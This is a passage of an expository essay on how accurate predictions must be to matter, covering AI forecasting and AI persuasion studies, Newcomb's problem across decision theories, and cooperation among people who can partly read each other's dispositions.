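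That margin may be small and short-lived. Jeffrey Liang built the winner of the September cup in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

An AI doesn't have to be more accurate than people to gain an advantage over them. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At five dollars each, the same money would pay for 2,000 forecasts. A trader with an AI that is only as accurate as her human rivals can search thousands of markets for wrong prices, and she can buy at 0.50 while they are still working out that the price should be 0.53.

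Outside markets, people usually want to know what would happen if they took a certain action. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there think that AI has improved since but is still behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause, which a company needs to know to choose between strategies. For example, a bad economy might help an opposition party win and still be bad after the election. A forecaster could then rightly expect a worse economy if that party wins, even if its policies would help.

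No one has been able to test how well today's AI systems forecast events many years ahead. Their recent success is therefore little evidence against Barak and Edelman's argument, which is about plans that take years.

### Persuasion without a model of the person

AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain may make it impossible for an AI to predict a particular person well enough to find the most persuasive message by testing thousands on a simulation of her. Even an extremely accurate copy of a brain, it argues, would stop matching the original within about a second. It also suggests that even a superintelligence may not be much better than people at manipulating people, and that simulating them wouldn't be the way to reach whatever limit there is.

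Barak and Edelman were also sceptical, remarking that superior intelligence is little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders added to agreement, compared with the control group, and how many more the AI systems added.

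| Human persuaders | Points added | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the coached debaters' experiment alone, and the others come from all three experiments combined. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

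This success didn't depend on a detailed model of each person. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to use the same strategy with everyone, which was to provide a lot of information. An AI could still adapt to what someone wrote during the conversation, but its lead seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Its average message had 294 words and took less than a second to write, while debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

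The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation and still did as well as the slowed-down AI.

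Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may give a persuader more chances to include an argument the person finds convincing. Suppose each claim has an independent 3% chance of being such an argument. Twelve claims would have a 31% chance of including at least one, and 37 claims would have a 68% chance. A persuader who could predict which argument would work would need only one claim, but a persuader who can write many claims quickly can do without that prediction.

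AI Impacts was therefore probably right that an AI wouldn't need to simulate people to persuade them well, but wrong if it expected human experts to be close to the limit. The experiments don't show that AI can persuade everyone of everything. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

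In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more. This experiment barely tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because participants were giving at most a pound to a good cause.

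## What does the near-perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem assume?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent is the one being predicted, and the predictor is almost never wrong. The usual argument for acting on the prediction doesn't need this superhuman ability. It can work with a predictor barely better than a coin toss, depending on which cases the predictor gets wrong.

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in about 1960 but never published it. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows these rules but not what the predictor expected.

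| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick describes the predictor's skill in words. As far as the agent knows, the predictor has never been wrong about her, and it has often been right about similar people facing the same boxes. So she believes its prediction is "almost certainly" correct this time too.

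Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that people split about evenly between taking one box and taking both. Newcomb himself would have taken one. Later polls have also been close. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem* reports, 39% preferred both boxes and 31% preferred one. In an online poll with 31,854 votes, cited in *Newcomb Paradox Again*, 53.5% chose one box.

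### Where does 50.05% come from?

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about her situation. Taking only the closed box is good news because it suggests that the predictor expected this choice and left her a million dollars.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whatever she chooses. If she takes one box, her expected payoff is 1,000,000q. If she takes both, it is

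1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

Taking one box has a higher expected value than taking both when the predictor's accuracy, q, is above 50.05% (2,000,000q > 1,001,000). At 51% accuracy, the expected values are $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for both. At 99%, they are $990,000 and $11,000, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, as it did for the fruit grower with the frost warning. If the open box holds K and the closed box may hold M, the threshold is ½ + K/(2M). When M is $1 million, the threshold is 75% with $500,000 in the open box and 95% with $900,000. An evidential theorist needs a near-perfect predictor only when the open box holds nearly as much as the closed one might.

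### Why causal decision theory takes both boxes

An agent using causal decision theory compares acts by what they would cause, holding fixed everything it can't influence. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the difference, though it may affect what p should be.

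In one of Nozick's examples, Joe knows his father was either Stu, who died of an inherited disease, or Tom, who didn't. The genes behind Stu's disease also incline people towards academic careers. Joe would like to be an academic. Becoming an athlete instead would be evidence that Tom was his father, but it couldn't change who his father was. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose a career on that basis. Causal theorists think leaving $1,000 in the open box is the same mistake.

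Two-boxers would leave the $1,000 in the open box if their choice really influenced what was in the closed box. The University of Notre Dame lecture *Newcomb's problem* describes a predictor that waits for the choice and then reaches back in time to fill the closed box accordingly. Taking only the closed box would clearly be right, even if this worked only 95% of the time. Far less influence would be enough, because raising the chance of the million by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1,000, and any larger effect would justify leaving the open box.

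Evidential theorists use the same figure. At an accuracy of 50.05%, the closed box holds the million for 50.05% of people who take one box and 49.95% of those who take both, a difference of 0.1 points. The two theories therefore agree on how big the difference has to be, but disagree about whether the choice must cause it or only be evidence of it. A more accurate predictor makes the choice stronger evidence, and so makes taking one box more tempting, but greater accuracy alone doesn't give the agent any influence.

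One-boxers reply that they get rich and two-boxers don't. The Notre Dame lecture adds that an onlooker would bet on the one-boxer to do better, and that the agent, who has the same evidence, seems to have no reason to think otherwise. A two-boxer can accept all this and agree that, with enough warning, she should have become a one-boxer. But once the predictor has acted, it is too late for that to help, and taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000.

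Nozick took both boxes, but he made an exception for a predictor known never to be wrong. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that this exception is irrational and comes from a known cognitive illusion. The arithmetic supports this, since for an evidential theorist each percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to the expected advantage of taking one box, including the step from 99% to 100%. For a causal theorist, taking both boxes still yields an extra $1,000 at 100% accuracy. Certainty would matter to her only if it made her suspect that her choice had some influence after all.

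Causal theorists disagree about the best argument for taking both boxes. The usual argument relies on the dominance principle that an agent should choose an act if it does better in every state she can't influence. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to this principle but still defend taking both, arguing from a link between rational choice and getting the most actual value.

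### One figure can hide two accuracies

The threshold of 50.05% assumes that the predictor is equally good with both kinds of people. Let a₁ be the share of one-boxers it predicts correctly, and a₂ the share of two-boxers. One box is then worth 1,000,000a₁, while both are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a₂. For an evidential theorist, one box is better only when

a₁ + a₂ > 1.001.

A predictor's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it meets this condition. The table compares five predictors in a population where 90% of people take one box.

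| Predictor | a₁ | a₂ | Overall accuracy | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good with both | 90% | 90% | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Always says "one box" | 100% | 0% | 90% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Recognises a few two-boxers | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | $950,000 | $901,000 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Always says "both" | 0% | 100% | 10% | $0 | $1,000 |

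The predictor that always predicts "one box" is right 90% of the time, but it gives every two-boxer the million, so even an evidential theorist should take both boxes. The predictor that recognises one two-boxer in ten is right less often, but with that predictor she should take one box, because one-boxers are 5 percentage points more likely than two-boxers to get the million. Among voters in the online poll, a predictor could reach 53.5% accuracy by always predicting "one box". That is well above 50.05%, but it still gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

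*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes a predictor that is never wrong but whose record is just as uninformative to the agent. It has no million to give, so it always leaves the closed box empty. An assistant explains this to all the players, who then take both boxes, as the predictor expected. Its record is perfect because nobody has tested it by taking only the closed box, and anyone who did would get nothing.

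The Notre Dame lecture avoids this problem by describing a better record. Its agent watches thousands of people play at a county fair and sees that one-boxers always find money in the closed box and two-boxers never do, so she has separate evidence about a₁ and a₂.

### Right about what it predicts, or right about what people do?

"Right 90% of the time" can also mean that when the predictor says "one box", the person takes one box in 90% of cases, and likewise for "both". But the agent needs to know the chance that the predictor said "one box" given that she takes one. Levi (1978) raised this objection in *Newcomb's many problems*, which first appeared in 1975. Schmidtz and Wright report that Levi proved that one of these probabilities can be 90% without the other being 90%.

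A predictor can be right 90% of the time whichever forecast it makes, and an evidential theorist should still sometimes take both boxes. As an extreme example, suppose a million people play and the predictor forecasts "one box" for only 100 of them. Ninety of those 100 take one box and win $1,000,000, while the other ten take both and win $1,001,000. The predictor forecasts "both" for the other 999,900 people. Of these, 899,910 take both boxes and win $1,000, while 99,990 take one box and find it empty. One-boxers therefore win an average of $899, and two-boxers win an average of $1,011.

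With the usual payoffs, the answer changes only if the predictions are this lopsided. If 10% of the predictions were "one box", one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers about $13,000. But the objection matters more when the open box holds more. If it held $500,000, two-boxers would average about $12,000 more than one-boxers with the same predictor, whereas one-boxers would average $300,000 more if a₁ and a₂ were both 90%.

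### What else does the record have to show?

Even good figures for a₁ and a₂ may not apply to the agent who is choosing. Suppose a predictor is right about 99% of ordinary people but can only guess what decision theorists will do. If decision theorists make up 1% of the players, its overall accuracy is 98.5%. A decision theorist who took one box because of that figure would give up $1,000 without improving her chance of getting the million. Nozick tries to rule this out by including predictions about the agent herself and people like her among the predictor's past successes.

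The predictor's mistakes may also depend on how people reason. Suppose it can detect only a person's first inclination. Of 1,000 players, 500 feel drawn to one box and take it, and 490 feel drawn to both and take them. The other ten feel drawn to one box, then reflect that the closed box's contents are already fixed, and take both. The predictor gets only these ten wrong, so a₁ is 100% and a₂ is 98%. Yet everyone who felt drawn to one box will find the million, whatever they choose. An agent who notices this inclination in herself should take both boxes even by evidential standards, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what the closed box contains.

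One-boxing makes evidential sense only if the million is more likely when the agent takes one box than when she takes both, given everything else she knows, including what she has noticed about her own thinking. A predictor could meet this condition by foreseeing her changes of mind as well as her inclinations.

If the predictor scans an agent's brain on Monday and she chooses on Friday, anything that changes her mind in between can also make the forecast wrong. The philosopher Simon Burgess argues that she should commit herself to one box before the scan, while she can still influence the prediction. After the scan, on his view, she should take both boxes if she can. But an agent who plans to switch may already have that plan on Monday, and a good enough scan would find it. To avoid detection, she would need to base her choice on something the scan couldn't reveal, such as a coin she hasn't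 yet tossed.

### How does the predictor do it?

Nozick doesn't explain how the predictor works. How it works matters to evidential theorists because it affects what the choice is evidence of. It matters even more in functional decision theory, a newer view that usually recommends taking one box. As *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* explains, the agent is choosing what her kind of algorithm outputs, and the predictor has modelled that same algorithm, so if she outputs "one box", the predictor's model does too.

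| How the predictor works | Evidential theory | Causal theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her character | One box, unless she already knows what it saw | Both | One box if it worked out how she would decide; otherwise both |
| Detects a common cause, such as a gene | One box, unless she knows whether she has the gene | Both | Both |
| Runs a simulation of her | One box | Both, unless she might be the simulation | One box |

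A predictor might judge the character of someone who follows functional decision theory from her letters and past decisions. If it uses them to work out how she would reason about the two boxes, its forecast depends on how she decides, so she has reason to take one box. If it has only noticed that people in her profession tend to take one box, its forecast would be the same however she decided, so she should take both. Real judges of character probably use some of each method, and it isn't clear how closely a forecast has to follow a person's reasoning to count as a model of her algorithm.

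The choice and the prediction could have a common cause. Suppose half of all people carry a gene, and 80% of carriers take one box but only 20% of non-carriers do. The predictor tests for the gene and leaves $1 million for every carrier, so it is right 80% of the time. An agent who doesn't know whether she carries the gene would expect $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both, so evidential theory favours one. If she has seen her test result, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the million is there, and evidential theory favours both. It also favours both if the gene works only by making people feel drawn to one box and she can tell whether she feels that way.

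Functional theorists take both boxes even without the test result, because the gene is not a copy of their reasoning and would be there whatever they decided. An earlier theory in the same family, from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, likewise recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but agrees with causal theory in Solomon's problem, where a common cause links the act to the outcome.

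The case for taking one box is strongest when the predictor simulates the agent. If the agent is a computer program that never acts at random, the predictor can run an exact copy on the same inputs and see what it does. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, the double is certain to throw one too. Leslie doesn't cause the second throw but "quasi-causes" it, and argues that quasi-causing is just as good as real causation for guaranteeing that things get done. A causal theorist can accept that the two throws always match and still deny that one causes the other.

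The copy doesn't have to be exact. If it matches the agent's choice 75% of the time, whichever choice she makes, then in the sense that matters to functional decision theorists, taking one box raises the probability of the million by 50 percentage points, from 25% to 75%. This is far more than the 0.1 points required.

Even a causal theorist can have reason to take one box if the predictor simulates her. If the simulation is detailed enough to have experiences like hers, she may not know whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she cares only about how much money the real agent gets. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she isn't, so she should take one box if the chance that she is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. This argument fails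 if the predictor can forecast her choice without creating anything that might be her.

### Are the two sides playing different games?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that there is no real conflict, because one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions. They represent the choice and the prediction as two linked random variables. There are two ways to divide control of them:

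- In the one-boxer's game, the agent sets the probability that she takes one box. The predictor sets the probability of each prediction given her choice, and so controls its own accuracy.
- In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction. The agent sets the probability of each choice and can make it independent of the prediction.

The best strategy is to take one box in the one-boxer's game and both boxes in the two-boxer's. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and the agent takes one box half the time. She will take one box in 90% of the cases where the prediction is one box, and in 10% of the others. Her choice is therefore correlated with the prediction, whereas in the two-boxer's game she can make it independent. The two games conflict in this way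 at any accuracy above 50%, unless she always makes the same choice, so Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring.

Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on the predictor being perfect, but its accuracy still matters to the one-boxer. If the predictor were right 50.02% of the time, taking one box would be worth $500,200 on average and taking both would be worth $500,800, so even by the one-boxer's reasoning the agent should take both.

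A more serious problem is that the two-boxer Wolpert and Benford describe doesn't believe the predictor can foresee her choice, whereas causal theorists usually do. They accept that most people who take both boxes will find the closed one empty, just as Joe can accept that careers are evidence about fathers. They only deny that taking one box would put money in the closed one. A causal theorist can therefore accept that a forecast is 99% accurate and still take both boxes, so choosing between Wolpert and Benford's games doesn't settle the dispute.

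Wolpert and Benford point out that their mathematics would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice and the predictor just watched what the agent did. But the order matters to a causal theorist. If the predictor filled the box after watching her choose, her choice would influence its contents and she would take only that box. Her argument for taking both boxes depends on the box being filled before she chooses, and a framework that treats the two cases alike leaves this out.

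Wolpert and Benford also concede in a footnote that, in causal terms, the agent moves first in the one-boxer's game, which contradicts Newcomb's story. A two-boxer could reply that only her own game fits the story. A different objection, in Wikipedia's entry, is that Newcomb's problem isn't a game in the technical sense, because the predictor has no preferences about the outcome.

### Do one-boxers doubt the story?

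The philosopher Dilip Ninan suggests that people are drawn to taking one box because they don't fully believe that their choice can't influence the prediction. Schmidtz and Wright argue similarly, asking the reader to imagine the closed box on a distant stage, with thumping noises underneath and a predictor who also works as a magician. With a million at stake, they argue, it would be foolish to trust an assurance that nothing can change what is in the box.

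A causal theorist should take one box if she sees even a very small chance that her choice controls the contents of the closed box. Suppose she gives probability c to the possibility that it controls them completely. Taking one box then gains her an average of $1,000,000c and loses her the $1,000 in the open box, so she should do it if c is above one in a thousand.

A near-perfect record can create this doubt. Suppose a causal theorist begins with a 1 in 10,000 suspicion of a trick that always works, and thinks an honest predictor would be right 90% of the time. After she sees 50 correct results in a row, the probability of a trick rises to almost 2%, because an honest predictor would have only about a 0.5% chance of such a run. She should now take one box. If she thought an honest predictor would be right 99% of the time, the same run would leave the probability of a trick below 0.02%, and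 she should take both. The predictor's accuracy can therefore matter to her, but only if it makes her doubt the story.

There is some evidence that people have such doubts. In a small 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants chose one box, but some may have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. J. L. Mackie went further and argued that the situation, taken as its inventors intended, "simply cannot occur", and *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes him with approval.

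Schmidtz and Wright support their explanation with a variant in which the closed box is transparent. They would then take both boxes, and they think the only thing that has changed is their confidence that their choice has no influence. But once the agent can see what is in the box, her choice is also no longer evidence about it, so an evidential theorist who never doubted the story would take both boxes too. The variant therefore can't show which of the two explanations is right.

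Schmidtz and Wright's other example is better. A woman is leaving with the closed box, still unopened, when someone offers her the extra $1,000. They think nobody would refuse it. If the predictor had also foreseen whether she would accept, evidential theory would still tell her to refuse. Anyone who takes only the closed box on the stage but would accept the money at the door probably did suspect some influence.

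A committed one-boxer would also refuse the money at the door. She can believe all of Nozick's description, including that the contents are fixed, and still think she should do what people who find the million do. *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* similarly argues that the two sides differ in how they frame the premises rather than in whether they believe them. Doubt about the description probably explains why some people take one box, but removing it would not change an evidential or functional decision theorist's answer.

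## How accurately must players read each other before cooperation or commitment pays?

A predictable player loses money in matching pennies but can get rich in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor rewards people it expects to take one box. Everyday dealings are often more like Newcomb's problem, since people prefer to lend to, work with and trust those they expect to cooperate. In such dealings, an agent can gain from letting others predict her if they do so accurately enough. Her advantage is how much more she can expect to earn by being cooperative than by being uncooperative.

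### A partner who cooperates only with cooperators

Suppose Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma once with Bob. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Bob cooperates exactly when he predicts that Alice will, and his prediction is right with probability q whether she cooperates or defects.

Suppose Bob reads Alice's disposition correctly with probability q. If she is disposed to cooperate, she gets 3 when he reads her correctly and nothing when he doesn't, or 3q on average. If she is disposed to defect, she gets 1 when he reads her correctly and 5 when he doesn't, or 5 − 4q on average. She does better with the cooperative disposition when q is above 5/7, about 71%. At 80% accuracy she averages 2.4 with it instead of 1.8, but at 60% she averages 1.8 instead of 2.6.

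Bob can be a much worse judge of character if the helper loses little compared with what the other player gains. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 10. Alice then earns 10q − 1 if she is cooperative and 10(1 − q) if she is not, so she does better by cooperating when Bob's accuracy, q, is above 55%.

For the general condition, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Bob reads a share a₁ of cooperators correctly and a share a₂ of defectors. A cooperative disposition pays if

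a₁(R − S) + a₂(T − P) > T − S.

If he is equally good with both, his accuracy has to exceed

(T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

When cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, the accuracy needed for cooperation to be worthwhile is ½ + c/(2b). The same formula gives 50.05% in Newcomb's problem.

A causal reasoner can accept all of this, because it is about choosing a disposition. Under causal decision theory, Alice should defect once Bob has made his prediction, just as she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But if she can shape her character before he reads it, her choice influences his prediction, so she has an ordinary causal reason to become a cooperator. Secretly planning to defect at the last moment wouldn't help her, because that plan would already be part of the character he reads.

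### Gauthier's translucent people

Bob's behaviour also needs explaining, since he would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting whenever he expects Alice to cooperate. The philosopher David Gauthier's answer is that Bob has a cooperative disposition too. *Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) takes up a problem from Thomas Hobbes, whose "Foole" accepts that making agreements is rational but asks why anyone should keep one when they would gain more by breaking it.

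Gauthier compares straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever is best for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who keep to fair cooperative arrangements with people they expect to do the same and otherwise look after themselves. If people were transparent, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them, but straightforward maximisers would do better if people were opaque. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

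Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, she wrongly trusts him with probability q, and he exploits her. In every other case, both players get P. The constrained maximiser then expects

P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S),

and the straightforward maximiser expects P + rq(T − P). In this notation, Gauthier's condition for constrained maximisation to pay is

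p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P).

The first term compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second is the harm that straightforward maximisers do to those who trust them, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

The table applies the condition to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its last column assumes that each judgement of another person is independently right with the same probability, and that two constrained maximisers cooperate only if both judge correctly.

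| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 77% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 88% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 98% |

Moderately good judges of character can sustain cooperation once it is common, but a few cooperators among many defectors must judge character almost perfectly. Gauthier's argument is therefore better at explaining why cooperation lasts than how it began.

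*Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) describes Gauthier's conclusion that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. Gauthier also holds that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational, but a causal reasoner can deny this. For example, a shopkeeper might deter thieves by being disposed to chase them at any risk to himself, but it doesn't follow that he acts rationally when he runs into traffic after a stolen umbrella.

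### How well can strangers read each other?

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people cooperate even when they would gain more by defecting, and that these emotions show in their faces and voices. In 1993 he tested part of this idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They had 99 people talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Participants could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises. The participants' 198 predictions of each other's choices were more accurate than chance.

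*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and combines them with Frank's and two others. It measures accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means people did no better than chance. The combined ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

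People would get a ratio of 2.19 if they correctly identified about 60% of cooperators and 60% of defectors, and the interval corresponds to accuracies between 54% and 65%. That accuracy is probably enough when a cooperator gives up 1 to give the other player 10, but not when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, or in the experiments' own games. With Frank's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a cooperative disposition would have needed 75% accuracy to be an advantage, and with the payoffs in two of the new studies it would have needed 84%.

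These estimates leave out people who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so counting them would raise the accuracy. The results also varied between studies. Sparks and colleagues found a ratio of 4.0 when participants knew their partners would learn what they had done, but a ratio of 0.9, no better than guessing, in the study with the largest groups.

How well players read each other may depend heavily on whether they can talk about the game first. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes before learning about the game. They then predicted 109 of 206 decisions correctly, compared with about 108 expected by chance. In 87% of cases, they expected the other person to do what they had just done themselves. Manson and colleagues point out that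 when people can make promises beforehand, the task becomes detecting liars, which may be a different skill.

### Could defectors fake the signs?

If cooperators do well because they look trustworthy, a defector who looks equally trustworthy will do even better. Suppose Bob recognises 80% of cooperators and 80% of ordinary defectors, and cooperates only with players he takes for cooperators. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperators earn 2.4 on average and ordinary defectors 1.8, but a perfect mimic, whom Bob takes for a cooperator 80% of the time, earns 4.2. If more than a quarter of defectors are perfect mimics, defectors earn more on average than cooperators.

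Manson and colleagues argue that the difficulty of faking real guilt and sympathy, which a defender of Frank could point to, would only delay mimicry. Natural selection would favour any mutation that let defectors send the same signals as easily as cooperators do. They also have a small piece of evidence for mimicry. In one analysis, which took account of each guesser's own decision, students expected more cooperation from people with more psychopathic traits.

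Reading people can remain useful despite mimicry, because readers can improve too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an arms race that could end in a standoff or in an advantage for one side. Frank argued that people's effort to scrutinise others should rise with the harm that cheats do. By the same logic, cheats' effort to deceive should rise with what they can gain. If cheats became very rare, scrutiny would hardly be worth the effort, and cheating would become advantageous again. One plausible result is a population in which people usually cooperate but sometimes meet a successful cheat.

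### Believing that a change of mind will show

In Gauthier's argument, Alice chooses her disposition before anyone reads it. Translucency could also give her a reason to cooperate at the moment she acts, if she thinks Bob might notice her changing her mind. Halpern and Pass developed a general framework for such beliefs in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). Capraro and Halpern used it in *Translucent Players* (2014) to explain why people cooperate in experiments.

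Suppose Alice intends to cooperate, which costs her c and gives Bob b, and Bob can do the same for her. She thinks he will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switches to defecting, he will notice with probability α and defect too. If she keeps to her plan, she expects βb − c. If she switches, she saves c, but her chance of receiving b falls to (1 − α)β, so she expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

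αβb ≥ c.

When c is 1, b is 10 and she thinks Bob has a 60% chance of cooperating, she should cooperate if she thinks he has at least a one in six chance of noticing a switch to defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold rises to two in three.

A causal reasoner can accept this argument about a single act, because Alice believes that switching would cause Bob to defect. Her belief doesn't have to be true for the argument to work. In many experiments it can't be true, since the players are anonymous and use computers. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring the belief with them from everyday life, where others often do notice when someone switches.

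Their model fits several patterns in experiments, such as people cooperating more when it requires a smaller sacrifice or brings a larger benefit. It also fits Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's finding that 63% of people defected when they didn't know the other player's choice, but about 90% did when they knew it. If the other player has already chosen, they can't react to a change of mind, so translucency gives no reason to cooperate.

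Still, this isn't strong evidence for the model. In a 2016 version of *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, fits all the main patterns they consider. They also call for experiments to test whether people believe they are translucent, and how strongly.

### Commitment through a noisy signal

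A player may also want others to know what she has already done. Suppose one firm, the leader, can build a large or a normal factory, and a rival then chooses between a small and a normal one. The payoffs below come from an example by Kyle Bagwell, which Turocy (2016) works through in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The factories are added here to make the example concrete. The leader's payoff comes first.

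| | Rival builds small | Rival builds normal |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader builds normal | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If neither firm can see the other's choice, the leader builds a normal factory, because that earns it 1 more than a large one whatever the rival does. The rival also builds a normal factory, and the leader gets 4. If the rival can see the leader's factory before choosing, the leader builds a large one and the rival responds with a small one. The leader then gets 5, so commitment is worth 1 to it.

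Bagwell showed in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that even slight noise in what the rival observes can remove the leader's whole advantage. Suppose the rival gets a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the leader were certain to build large in equilibrium, the rival would know this, dismiss any report of a normal factory as a mistake, and build small whatever report she got. But then the leader could build a normal factory and get 6, so building large for certain can't be an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither firm randomises, both build normal factories.

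Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They proved that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. If reports are 99% accurate, the leader in this equilibrium builds a large factory 99% of the time. The rival always builds small after a report of a large factory. A report of a normal factory is equally likely to be true or false, so she is willing to randomise after one, and builds small 49% of the time. Her responses make the leader indifferent between the two sizes, and he earns 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

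Turocy finds that this high-commitment equilibrium lasts until accuracy falls to 75%, where the leader still averages 4.5. The leader will build large only if the report changes the rival's choice enough. Building large lowers his payoff by 1 (c), and having a small rival raises it by 2 (b), so ½ + c/(2b) gives 75% here too.

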